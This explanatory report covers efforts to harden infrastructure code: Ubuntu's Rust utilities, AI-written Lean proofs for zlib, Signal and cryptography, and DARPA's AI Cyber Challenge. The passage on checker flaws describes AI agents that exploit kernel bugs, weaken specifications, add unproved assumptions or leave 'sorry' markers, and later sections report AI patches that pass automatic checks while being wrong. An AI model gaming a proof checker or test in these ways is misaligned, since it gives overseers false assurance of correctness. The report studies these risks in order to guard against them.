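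Rust's compiler supports fewer kinds of processor than C compilers do, which is an obstacle for older machines. This hardly affects Ubuntu, which runs on a handful of modern processor types, but Debian's volunteers also maintain versions for machines that nobody has made for years. In October 2025 Julian Andres Klode, a developer of Debian's package manager APT who also worked on Ubuntu's switch, announced that APT would require Rust from May 2026 at the earliest. He gave the maintainers of any version without a working Rust compiler six months to get one or retire the version. Losing support may be acceptable for hobbyists' machines, but it is a more serious problem for industrial equipment with unusual processors, which people depend on and which can be expensive to replace.

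The most important objection is that the old tools were not broken. One participant in the discussion of *Carefully But Purposefully Oxidising Ubuntu* checked GNU's CVE record, concluded that the switch was not about security, and wanted Ubuntu to support the existing software instead. Another replied that the purpose was to prevent future flaws, regardless of the past record. Holwerda was also hesitant about replacing well-tested programs, but was glad that Ubuntu's users would find the problems first.

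GNU's tools still have memory errors. corrode lists nine from GNU's release notes since 2021, including a buffer overflow in `pwd` that GNU fixed in 2026. Only one of the nine has a CVE number. Zellic found 113 issues in uutils, but the two counts are not comparable, because Zellic's specialists searched uutils for four months, while the GNU errors were found during normal work. corrode concedes that the audit cannot prove the Rust code free of memory errors, and that GNU has had 40 years to find its mistakes.

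So far, the critics have the stronger case on the core utilities. These programs mostly handle local files and permissions, and according to uutils' own policy, none of them offers a service over a network. Memory errors in them are therefore less useful to a distant attacker than errors in an image decoder or a network library. Most of what can go wrong involves timing, permissions and exact behaviour, where GNU's long experience matters and Rust helps little. The case for the switch may get stronger as uutils fixes its logic errors, since Rust should keep preventing new memory errors as people change the code. But an old parser that reads files from strangers, the Great Refactor's preferred target, would be a better place to start.

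### What to budget for after translation

The Great Refactor sets aside $5 million for outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs. Split across 570 libraries the size of curl, that is about $8,800 each, which would buy 11 days of one engineer's time at the proposal's salaries. Zellic spent parts of four months on the core utilities. A single parser needs less time because it is much smaller than a hundred utilities, but the 11 days would also have to cover a second review after the fixes.

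Staff time is a tighter limit. Ubuntu's update names four people on Canonical's internal team. If they spent half their time on the switch for a year, it took two person-years, not counting work by Zellic or the uutils developers. If only one in ten of the Great Refactor's libraries needed as much, those 57 libraries would take 114 person-years, more than half of what a staff of 43 can supply in five years.

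AI could reduce both figures. Models can already help with security reviews, and the audit provides a useful list of what to look for. corrode suggests treating any code that uses the same file name twice as a race condition until someone shows otherwise. An AI reviewer could apply that rule to every translated library at little cost. It could also compare the order of operations in the old and new versions, which might have caught the fault in `chroot`. Unlike an audit of one project, such a check would get cheaper with each library it covered.

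AI does less to shorten the time users take to switch. Canonical was able to test the Rust tools on users of 25.10 before offering them to LTS users, and to restore a GNU command when its replacement failed. A mass rewrite would need the same options, so somebody would have to be paid to maintain the C version of each library until its users have switched. Ubuntu 26.04 still relies on GNU for three commands and gets standard security updates for five years, so Canonical will be responsible for both sets of tools until 2031. The Great Refactor's budget also covers five years in total.

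## Using AI to prove infrastructure code correct

Rust's compiler did not catch any of the 44 flaws that Canonical published after auditing Ubuntu's Rust utilities. It checks how a program uses memory, but not whether the program behaves correctly. Formal verification can also rule out incorrect behaviour for every possible input, if someone first specifies exactly what correct behaviour is. Until recently hardly anyone could afford it, but AI has made the proofs much cheaper, so more of the work is now deciding what to prove and what to assume.

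### The parts of a proof

zlib, a C library that compresses data and restores it, is a good example because its main job is easy to describe. Senjak (2018) mentions web traffic and secure remote logins among its uses.

A proof starts from a specification. For a compression library, the obvious one is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, it looks roughly like this:

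```lean
theorem round_trip (file : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : file.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress file level) = .ok file
```

The first two lines introduce any file smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level. The last line is the claim to prove.

The proof also needs a model, a mathematical description of what the program does. A Lean program is already a mathematical function, so it can serve as its own model. With C or Rust, a tool has to translate the code into mathematics first, and if the translation is wrong, the proof applies to a different program from the one that runs.

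The proof has to cover every file, which no number of tests can do. Take a toy compressor that replaces each run of a repeated letter with a count and the letter, so that `aaab` becomes `3a1b`. Compressing and then decompressing an empty file returns an empty file. Now suppose this round trip returns some file unchanged, and add one letter to the front of that file. If the letter matches the first run, the compressor raises that run's count by one. Otherwise it adds a new run of length one. Either way, decompression returns the old file with the new letter in front. Adding letters this way can build any file from an empty one, so the round trip returns every file unchanged. A proof about zlib uses the same kind of reasoning but needs far more steps.

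Finally, a checker goes through the steps of the proof. Lean's checker is called the kernel, and *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) puts the size of a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines. The kernel should reject any wrong step, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But users still have to trust the kernel, the specification, any translation into a model, the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the runtime, which is the code a language adds to every program for jobs such as requesting memory.

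### What the round-trip theorem leaves open

A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. A compressor and decompressor that implemented the zlib format with the same mistake would also satisfy it, though they would fail on files from other software.

For security, the biggest gap is that the theorem covers only files that `compress` produced, and attackers can make their own. *Why verify zlib?* (Cuoq, 2013) describes a buffer overflow that Tavis Ormandy found in zlib in 2005. An attacker could trigger it with a malformed data stream, yet a library with that flaw could still restore every file it had compressed itself.

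Closing this gap requires a second specification under which the decompressor must, for any input bytes, stop, stay within a memory limit, and return either data or an error. Lean's memory safety already rules out most overflows, but not crashes from running out of memory. Neither specification covers timing, which could reveal a secret key, as it could the password in the earlier C example. Proving that no such leak can happen requires a model that includes timing.

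### An AI-written zlib and the flaws outside its proof

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes an experiment by Kim Morrison at the Lean FRO in which Claude converted zlib to Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, got it through zlib's existing tests and then proved the round-trip theorem, which says that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The tests check that the code agrees with the real format, which the theorem does not cover. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress.

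The one-gigabyte limit had no practical purpose; Claude had picked a bound big enough to finish the proof. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), the limit was gone by June 2026, and the theorem covered files up to whatever maximum the caller sets.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested the result, called lean-zip, by having another Claude agent attack it. The agent did not know that the code came with proofs, because kirancodes had removed the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105 million runs in all, and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two other flaws.

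One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose recorded data size was several exabytes crashed the program.

The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store *n* bytes, a function in the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It holds this sum in 64 bits, so the sum wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23, and the runtime gets 23 bytes but may write far more into them. Every Lean program that handles bytes uses this function, and its correctness was an assumption in every proof about such a program.

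A ZIP file could trigger both flaws because the same check was missing. Proving that lean-zip never requests more memory than the file could justify would have prevented a ZIP file from triggering either flaw this way, though the runtime would still have needed repair.

The absence of memory errors is good evidence for this way of writing software, but it is partly due to Lean itself, even without proofs. The archive code, which had no proofs, also had no memory errors of its own. The proofs also showed that decompression is correct, which fuzzing for crashes barely tests.

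Products still use the C version. In December 2025 and January 2026, six auditors from 7ASecurity spent 32 working days on it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the work.

### The price of a proof, before and after AI

The usual benchmark is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code met its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C, ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. The team spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). At the $200,000 salary in the Great Refactor's budget, 20 person-years comes to about $460 per line of C. Proving 100 million lines at that price would cost $46 billion.

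Proofs are now far cheaper, at least for small, well-defined code. In an experiment described on the blog ImperialViolet, a programmer wrote a simple decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format than zlib's, and asked language models to prove four properties of a table the decompressor builds. Several models did so in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to restructure the code first. An attempt to prove that hand-optimised machine code was equivalent to Lean functions worked only for tiny functions.

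Larger proofs have also become faster to write. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the rules that keep memory references safe in Move, a language for blockchain programs. The proof took 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, according to Lean's talk. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, and one of them, how to reason about calls between functions, took two days. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, into Lean in six weeks. This was easier than writing the original proof because the agents could follow it.

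In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent proved code correct against a specification it could not change. Its proof was less than half as long as the human-written proof, and most of its proof functions had no counterpart there, so the agent had not simply copied it. When the checker produced a counterexample to one of the agent's intermediate claims, the agent corrected the claim.

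Success rates depend on the language. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that when models wrote both a program and its proof, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny is designed for verification and leaves many of the steps to an automatic solver. For proofs about existing code, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are from November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The clearest sign that writing proofs is becoming much easier comes from mathematics. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean.

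### Proofs for encryption in use

Cryptographic code was an early target because it is compact, has written standards and protects nearly everything else. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and proving it correct in Lean. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the code in use rarely looks like the algorithm in a standard, because engineers have tuned it for speed and particular processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." In May 2026, Apple published proofs for two encryption algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Reinhardt reports that the proofs cover code on 2.5 billion active devices.

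The most ambitious AI-written proof establishes security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). People and AI models first wrote the specifications, and experts reviewed every one. Google DeepMind's agents then wrote the proofs on their own, in about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The project took four weeks.

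The agents worked on compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the Rust compiler, but they do have to trust a formal description of what each processor instruction does. That description and the specifications total about 26,000 lines, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. One theorem is that stealing a key does not reveal earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes private again some time after an attacker temporarily breaks into a device.

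DeepMind found no new flaws in the code it covered. To check that the method could detect flaws, the team put two old Signal bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the agents proved the copy insecure.

The proof doesn't cover the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents examined a small test program for one-to-one messages, not all of libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation, use across several devices, and leaks through timing or power use as outside the proof. Such gaps matter in practice. Truong, Terzo and Paterson (2026), in *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal*, found two practical attacks through poorly documented features that earlier formal analyses had missed.

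The method also needs a lot of computing power, according to Google, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

### When the checker is wrong

A reader of Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) asked who was going to read six million lines of proof. Nobody has to, as long as the kernel, the program that checks the proof, works correctly. But in August 2026 a message on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, described a flaw that let the Lean kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a false statement, so an attacker could use the flaw to "prove" any program correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a Lean bug to get a few lines accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof in Lean takes 13 million lines.

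Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to trigger such flaws; the one on Openwall requires a program built to feed the kernel malformed definitions. But an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is more likely to find a loophole than a mathematician is. Checking proofs with two independent kernels helps because they are less likely to share a bug. However, skybrian quotes an account of a false proof that passed both Lean's kernel and the main independent one because of two unrelated errors. Once a kernel is fixed, anyone can run the old proofs through it again, which takes much less work than finding them again.

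An agent can also prove the wrong thing. It might weaken the specification, add an unproved assumption, or leave a `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) warns that a successful check does not show that the agent kept the intended statement. It addresses this by isolating the agent and then checking which assumptions the finished proof depends on. For some tasks, a separate program also compares the result with the original statement.

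### Public and philanthropic programmes

DARPA's PROVERS programme funds tools that should let engineers who are not proof specialists keep a proof working as the software changes. One team, led by Collins Aerospace, builds on seL4. This is the right problem to work on for infrastructure, because a proof of last year's version is of limited use. However, PROVERS does not aim to prove a list of open-source libraries correct.

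*Safeguarded AI* (2024), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), plans a £59 million programme with a different aim, which is to build AI systems whose actions come with mathematical guarantees, for example when they help to run a power grid. A single large research effort would do the machine-learning work. The programme's specifications describe the physical world, which is much harder to model than a file format. Better tools for writing specifications could help with software too, but they would be a by-product.

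Signal Shot is the nearest thing to a proof campaign for deployed software. It is a joint effort by Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes it as funding a machine-checked proof of Signal's messaging software. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), the first stage is to prove that the protocol's design is secure and, separately, that individual Rust functions are correct. The second stage connects the two, and the third covers how sessions and protocols work together.

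DeepMind made that connection first for one-to-one messages, seven months after Tegmark presented the plan. Signal Shot can still cover more of the software, and its tools are public. One tool lists every unproved assumption and the reason for it, so a library's users can see what they are trusting.

De Moura has the broadest plan, a "verified stack" of cryptography, compression, the SQLite database, compilers, and parsers for formats such as web addresses and certificates. Much of this is also on the Great Refactor's list of targets. De Moura's essay describes where verification should go but gives no budget or timetable.

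### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

De Moura argues that as AI takes over programming and proof, writing specifications becomes an engineer's main work. People who have tried this mostly agree. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions everyone has to trust was harder than getting the proofs. The company also found an error in its mathematics during the experiment. Tegmark's slides likewise assign specifications to people ("Humans write the specs").

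The Signal figures allow a rough estimate of how much people would still have to read. If each of the Great Refactor's 570 curl-sized libraries needed 26,000 trusted lines, reviewers reading 1,000 lines a day would need 59 person-years. DeepMind's agents also marked about 1% of the code for expert review. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines, the total rises to about 210 person-years. Reading all 100 million lines of Rust would take 400 person-years. The saving could be larger because every library can share the description of the processor, but someone also has to write the specifications, which takes longer than reading them.

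AI can draft the properties to be proved. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), one agent writes a property that should be true of a program, or one that should be false, and a second agent tries to prove or refute it. When the system is used for training, the first agent earns a reward if the property turns out to be true or false as requested. This is a good way to catch properties that are false by accident, but it does not catch true ones that fail to capture what the program is for. For example, a compression program could satisfy a theorem that decompressing its output returns the original data without compressing anything.

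Planting bugs in the code helps find omissions in a specification. If a decompressor that ignores its memory limit still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. DeepMind's test with old Signal bugs worked on the same principle, and AI could plant thousands of bugs in every library. But the method reveals an omission only if a person or model thought to plant a bug that exposes it.

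As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that the fast one matches it. This works well for a format with a clear public standard. But Senjak, who formalised zlib's format by hand, found the standard hard to read and could only test the specification on sample files, because there was nothing more basic to prove it against. For an old library with no standard, someone still has to decide which behaviour is intended, as DARPA's TRACTOR teams found.

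Some useful specifications need almost no writing, though. "Never crashes, whatever the input" is the same for every parser, and it covers the gap that the round-trip theorem leaves. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run automatically with every code change and warn Signal's engineers if the change could make the core of a new encryption component halt unexpectedly. For mass hardening, this limited goal looks like a better start than full correctness, because hundreds of libraries could share one specification.

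So the claim about specifications is right for full correctness but overstated for basic safety. The tools are a bottleneck too. Lean's developers found that processing time grew faster than program length, which would have made verifying something as large as Signal too slow, so they rebuilt part of the system.

### Why translate to Rust first

The three-line `swap` function from the discussion of TRACTOR shows why the Great Refactor treats Rust as a step towards proof. In C, a proof about `swap(int *x, int *y)` has to consider that `x` and `y` may be the same address, and that writing to either could change data elsewhere in the program. In safe Rust, the compiler has already ruled this out. A tool called Aeneas can therefore turn the Rust version into a Lean function with no memory in it at all, roughly:

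```lean
def swap (x y : I32) := (y, x)
```

This function takes two numbers and returns them in the opposite order, and proving things about it is easy. The difference in difficulty between this kind of proof and one about C grows with the size of the program, because a proof about C has to track memory throughout.

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) applied this method to cryptographic code for the Ethereum blockchain. They translated the Rust into Lean with Aeneas or a similar tool, took the mathematical definitions from existing libraries, and used two commercial AI provers to fill in the proofs. SymCrypt's engineers also use Aeneas and can write ordinary safe Rust without adapting it for the proof.

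Proof could also catch mistakes made in translation, provided the specification comes from a standard and not from the old C code.

This approach is weakest on `unsafe` Rust, which Aeneas does not translate. According to Lean's talk, `unsafe` code causes about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. Google engineers are building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers state in Lean what each `unsafe` operation requires and guarantees. A drop-in replacement for a C library needs `unsafe` code at its boundary, so that code would need either Anneal or careful review.

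Code written in languages other than Rust can also be proved correct. The seL4 team proved C directly, and DeepMind's agents worked on machine code, which could in principle be compiled from any language. But a machine-code proof applies to only one compiled program. DeepMind proved version 0.105.4 of libsignal for 64-bit ARM processors running Linux, and a new version or a different processor would require repeating at least some of the work. For a library used in thousands of products, it is better to prove the source code, even if users then have to trust a compiler.

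Another option is to go straight to Lean, as Claude did with zlib. That avoids one translation, but ImperialViolet's simple decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one, and Lean programs depend on the runtime in which kirancodes' agent found the overflow. Makers of small devices would probably accept Rust more readily, but their products would have to keep running the C version of each library until it had been translated, tested and proved correct.

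## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge as a partial precedent

Finding and fixing vulnerabilities can make C code safer long before anyone rewrites it or proves it correct. The largest competition to automate this work was the AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, software that finds vulnerabilities, demonstrates them and patches them without human help.

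DARPA held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report of the team that won AIxCC, describes the earlier contest's targets as simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture. AIxCC used real open-source projects, and teams could use commercial language models.

### Six days without human help

The fullest account of the contest is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database. Several of the researchers competed, including members of the winning team, but staff from the company that ran the contest checked the figures.

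Seven of 42 entrants got through the semifinal in August 2024. Each received $2 million to improve its system for the final, which lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits for the final. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that teams could not intervene in their systems after deploying them, so a single failure could put a team out of the contest.

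The organisers chose 24 projects that infrastructure or healthcare depends on, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. They include curl, Log4j, and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The smallest has 16,000 lines of code and Wireshark has 4.9 million. Every scored project had at least one fuzzing harness, a small program that passes generated input to the code under test. Most harnesses came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, and the organisers added projects to it where necessary.

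They then planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were new flaws based on old ones, because published flaws and their fixes might have been in a language model's training data. Many were memory errors, but others would remain after a rewrite in Rust, such as allowing a file name to make a program write outside the intended directory.

In 16 challenges the systems had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32 they had six hours to examine one proposed change, as they might when a developer submits new code. The changes with planted flaws were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines. Eight of the 32 had no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could find real ones.

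### Points for patches, speed and accuracy

A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for judging whether a warning from another tool was right. Linking the input, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw earned it up to 7 more, but a wrong link could lose it as many. The points for inputs, patches and judgments fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

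The organisers also reduced a team's score on each challenge if too many of its submissions were wrong. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, gives the formula. If a share *r* of the submissions is correct, the score is multiplied by:

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A system that is right 90% of the time keeps 99.99% of its points, one that is right half the time keeps 94%, and one that is right 40% of the time keeps 87%. This scoring is far more lenient than a maintainer would be, because a volunteer who had to reject every second patch would probably stop reading them.

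In the semifinal, a team could score for patching a flaw only if it had also triggered that flaw. A rule in the final made the patches better. The organisers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs, so a patch that blocked only one way of reaching a flaw could fail on a rival's input.

### One overflow, from suspicion to patch

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* includes logs of how RoboDuck, the system that came third, handled one buffer overflow. RoboDuck starts with a long list of suspected bugs from language models and from a conventional program that analyses code without running it. A model then ranks the bugs by its confidence in each. This overflow began as a low-confidence report, and a second agent checked the code, confirmed it and added details.

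Next, three agents worked in parallel to find an input that would trigger the overflow. Theori explains that such agents pass side tasks to helpers. One helper works out how the harness reads its input and writes Python code to produce it, another answers questions about the source code, and a third uses a debugger to find out why an attempt failed. The added details made the flaw easy to trigger. One agent succeeded with an input containing about 64,000 copies of the letter A, and RoboDuck stopped the other two. The harness was compiled with a sanitizer, extra code that halts the program at a memory error and reports where it happened.

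RoboDuck's patching agent uses such a report to look for the cause and write a patch. It then rebuilds the program, reruns every known triggering input and runs the project's own tests. The agent tries again if anything fails and otherwise submits the patch.

A patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose a system had triggered the overflow in the earlier password check by typing nine letters. It might propose any of these repairs:

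```c
char typed[16];                           // A: make more room
strncpy(typed, input, 7); typed[7] = 0;   // B: copy only seven letters
if (strlen(input) > 7) return;            // C: refuse long input first
```

All three withstand the nine-letter input and still accept the right password, but only C is correct. A still overflows if the user types enough letters. B lets in anyone who types `letmein99`, because it cuts off the last two characters before comparing. Testing A against a rival's longer input would have exposed its flaw, but no triggering input would have exposed B's, because B never crashes.

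### Three designs

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis with three parts that searched for bugs independently and eight different agents that wrote patches. The bug-finding part for C made heavy changes to how each program was compiled, a method that finds more bugs but breaks more easily. Another part left compilation unchanged and relied more on language models, so that it would keep working if the C part failed.

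Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that Atlanta was apparently the only team to use its own specially trained models, which picked out the code that a patching agent needed to see. The team had learnt the value of such context on a semifinal challenge, where an off-the-shelf agent trying to repair the web server nginx produced code that compiled in 5 of 20 attempts, but in 18 of 20 when the team also gave it two missing type definitions.

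Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, came second with Buttercup, which used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Fuzzers did most of the searching for bugs, helped by test inputs written by a model. Four agents then handled each crash in a fixed order. The first looked for the cause, the second chose a strategy, the third wrote the patch, and the fourth studied any failure. The firm avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-priced ones to manage small, well-defined tasks.

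Theori gave its agents the most freedom. According to Theori (2025), its system RoboDuck was the only finalist that could produce an input to trigger a suspected bug without using fuzzing or similar techniques. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a flaw it had not triggered, and three such patches were correct. The table shows what each team submitted and spent, excluding duplicate patches.

| Team | Score | Patches judged | Correct | Computing and models |
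|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | $7,800 |

Theori lost 16.3 points under the accuracy rule and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have placed second without the penalty. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to agents working in parallel without enough checks for duplicates.

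### What the systems found and repaired

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but by its own counts it is a share of all those planted.

Many early reports give 77% and 61% instead. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* used a total of 70 planted flaws, which the administrator later corrected to 63. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change, so both percentages rose.

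In the semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The average time to patch fell from two hours in that round to 45 minutes in the final. Models and systems both improved between the two rounds, but the projects and rules also changed, so comparing the results gives only a rough measure of progress.

To test how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects in a laboratory. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 of the 29 that the fuzzer missed, which is the best evidence that AI helped. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random rarely produces a valid PDF or reverses a layer of encoding, but a language model can read the code and work out what input the program requires.

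Of those 22 flaws, 15 were in short code changes, which narrowed the search. Only seven could have been anywhere in a whole project, as flaws would be in a programme to clean up old libraries. Neither the fuzzer nor the finalists found two flaws planted in curl, because an input had to pass through several steps of encryption or encoding without a mistake to reach them.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and 6 in C. The maintainers of one project had already found and patched one of the C flaws during the contest. Teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java, but Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Most entries in their list are integer overflows or inputs that exhaust a program's memory or stack. These are worth fixing but are usually less dangerous than flaws that let an attacker break in. Two are buffer overflows, one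 in the curl challenge and one in Wireshark.

### Crashes, full disks and wrong patches

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, mainly because its system, Atlantis, kept working. Trail of Bits and Theori were close behind until the third of the contest's seven phases, when the challenges included Wireshark. Wireshark had 47 compiled harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, and both teams' systems probably failed because their disks filled up. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory early on, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Atlantis also had a failure, doing nothing on any of the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office files.

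Atlanta's system, Atlantis, was programmed not to patch fuzzing harnesses, which it identified by the letters "fuzz" in a file's path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, so Atlantis would not have patched anything in them. The projects in the final turned out not to have such names.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system with only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. This is partly good news for mass hardening, because reliability is an engineering problem that money can solve. But each project can break a system in its own way, and a programme covering hundreds of libraries would encounter many more of these problems than the competition did with 24 projects.

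Wrong patches are a bigger worry. The organisers judged 202 distinct patches, of which 99 were correct and 103 were wrong. Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team produced 89 of the wrong ones, but 18% of the other five teams' patches were also wrong.

Some of the patches that passed may be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the inputs that triggered the flaws and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave wrong colours along the edges. The finalists' systems had more checks than these two agents, but 43 is still best read as an upper limit on the number of flaws they patched correctly.

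Newer models repair more flaws correctly, but they still produce wrong patches that pass automatic checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of coding agents and models from early 2026 on the same 63 flaws. The best combination repaired about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of the best combination's patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

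The most common error was to stop the crash but change what the program did, as in repair B of the password check. The next most common was to treat the symptom and leave the cause. In a challenge modelled on the Log4j flaw, many agents restricted the dangerous feature when they should have disabled it. Having another model choose among three agents' patches improved the results, but adding more agents did not reliably help.

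AI models patch harder flaws less reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from 2026 on six serious real vulnerabilities and found that few patches were completely correct. They chose complex cases, so their result is weak evidence about the average flaw. But a wrong patch does the most damage when the flaw is complex and serious.

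### What $152 leaves out

DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of $152 per successful task. In Carney's slides, a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a warning and a set of links each count as one success, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw.

The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models. At $152 each, that would be about 2,360 successes, but the table of results in Zhang and colleagues' study implies only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. Duplicates may explain much of the gap, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 inputs for a single planted flaw. Dividing each team's spending by its correct patches gives a more useful price:

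- Theori: $1,590
- Trail of Bits: $2,080
- Team Atlanta: $3,330

These amounts are low even though they include the cost of finding the flaws. At the Great Refactor's salaries, $1,590 pays for two days of a Rust engineer's time. Costs may have fallen further since. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) puts the cost of validating and patching 948 Linux kernel flaws at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

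But these prices exclude development costs. The seven finalists received $14 million between them to prepare for the final, and the top three won another $8.5 million. A later programme could reuse their systems, so it would not have to pay all of this again.

It would have to pay for review every time. Zhang and colleagues spent $222 on model use for one of their two comparison agents and a person-week on checking its patches. At $200,000 a year, that week costs about $4,000, or 18 times as much as the model use. Reporting flaws to maintainers, and the maintainers' own time, would add to the cost.

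### Work on real projects after the contest

All seven teams released their systems as open source, and AIxCC has published the contest's infrastructure and challenges. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, was hard to run because it needed Microsoft's cloud and several tools for managing large groups of computers, so the team began work on a version for a single workstation. Trail of Bits already had a version of its system, Buttercup, that ran on a laptop.

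DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. DARPA also tracked how the teams worked with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database. DARPA paid out $830,000.

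That is $10,000 for each flaw, about 66 times the $152. The prize is a better guide than the $152 to what it takes to get experts to find a flaw, report it and deal with the project's maintainers, though it doesn't measure cost. DARPA still had 41% of the money left at the end, so something other than money probably held the work back.

The systems also had to change because they had produced data for a scoring program in the contest, and maintainers needed reports they could read. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine the software inside medical devices, because Buttercup needs source code and manufacturers usually supply only compiled machine code. That project, with the US health department, has fixed many vulnerabilities and is the biggest success so far with infrastructure.

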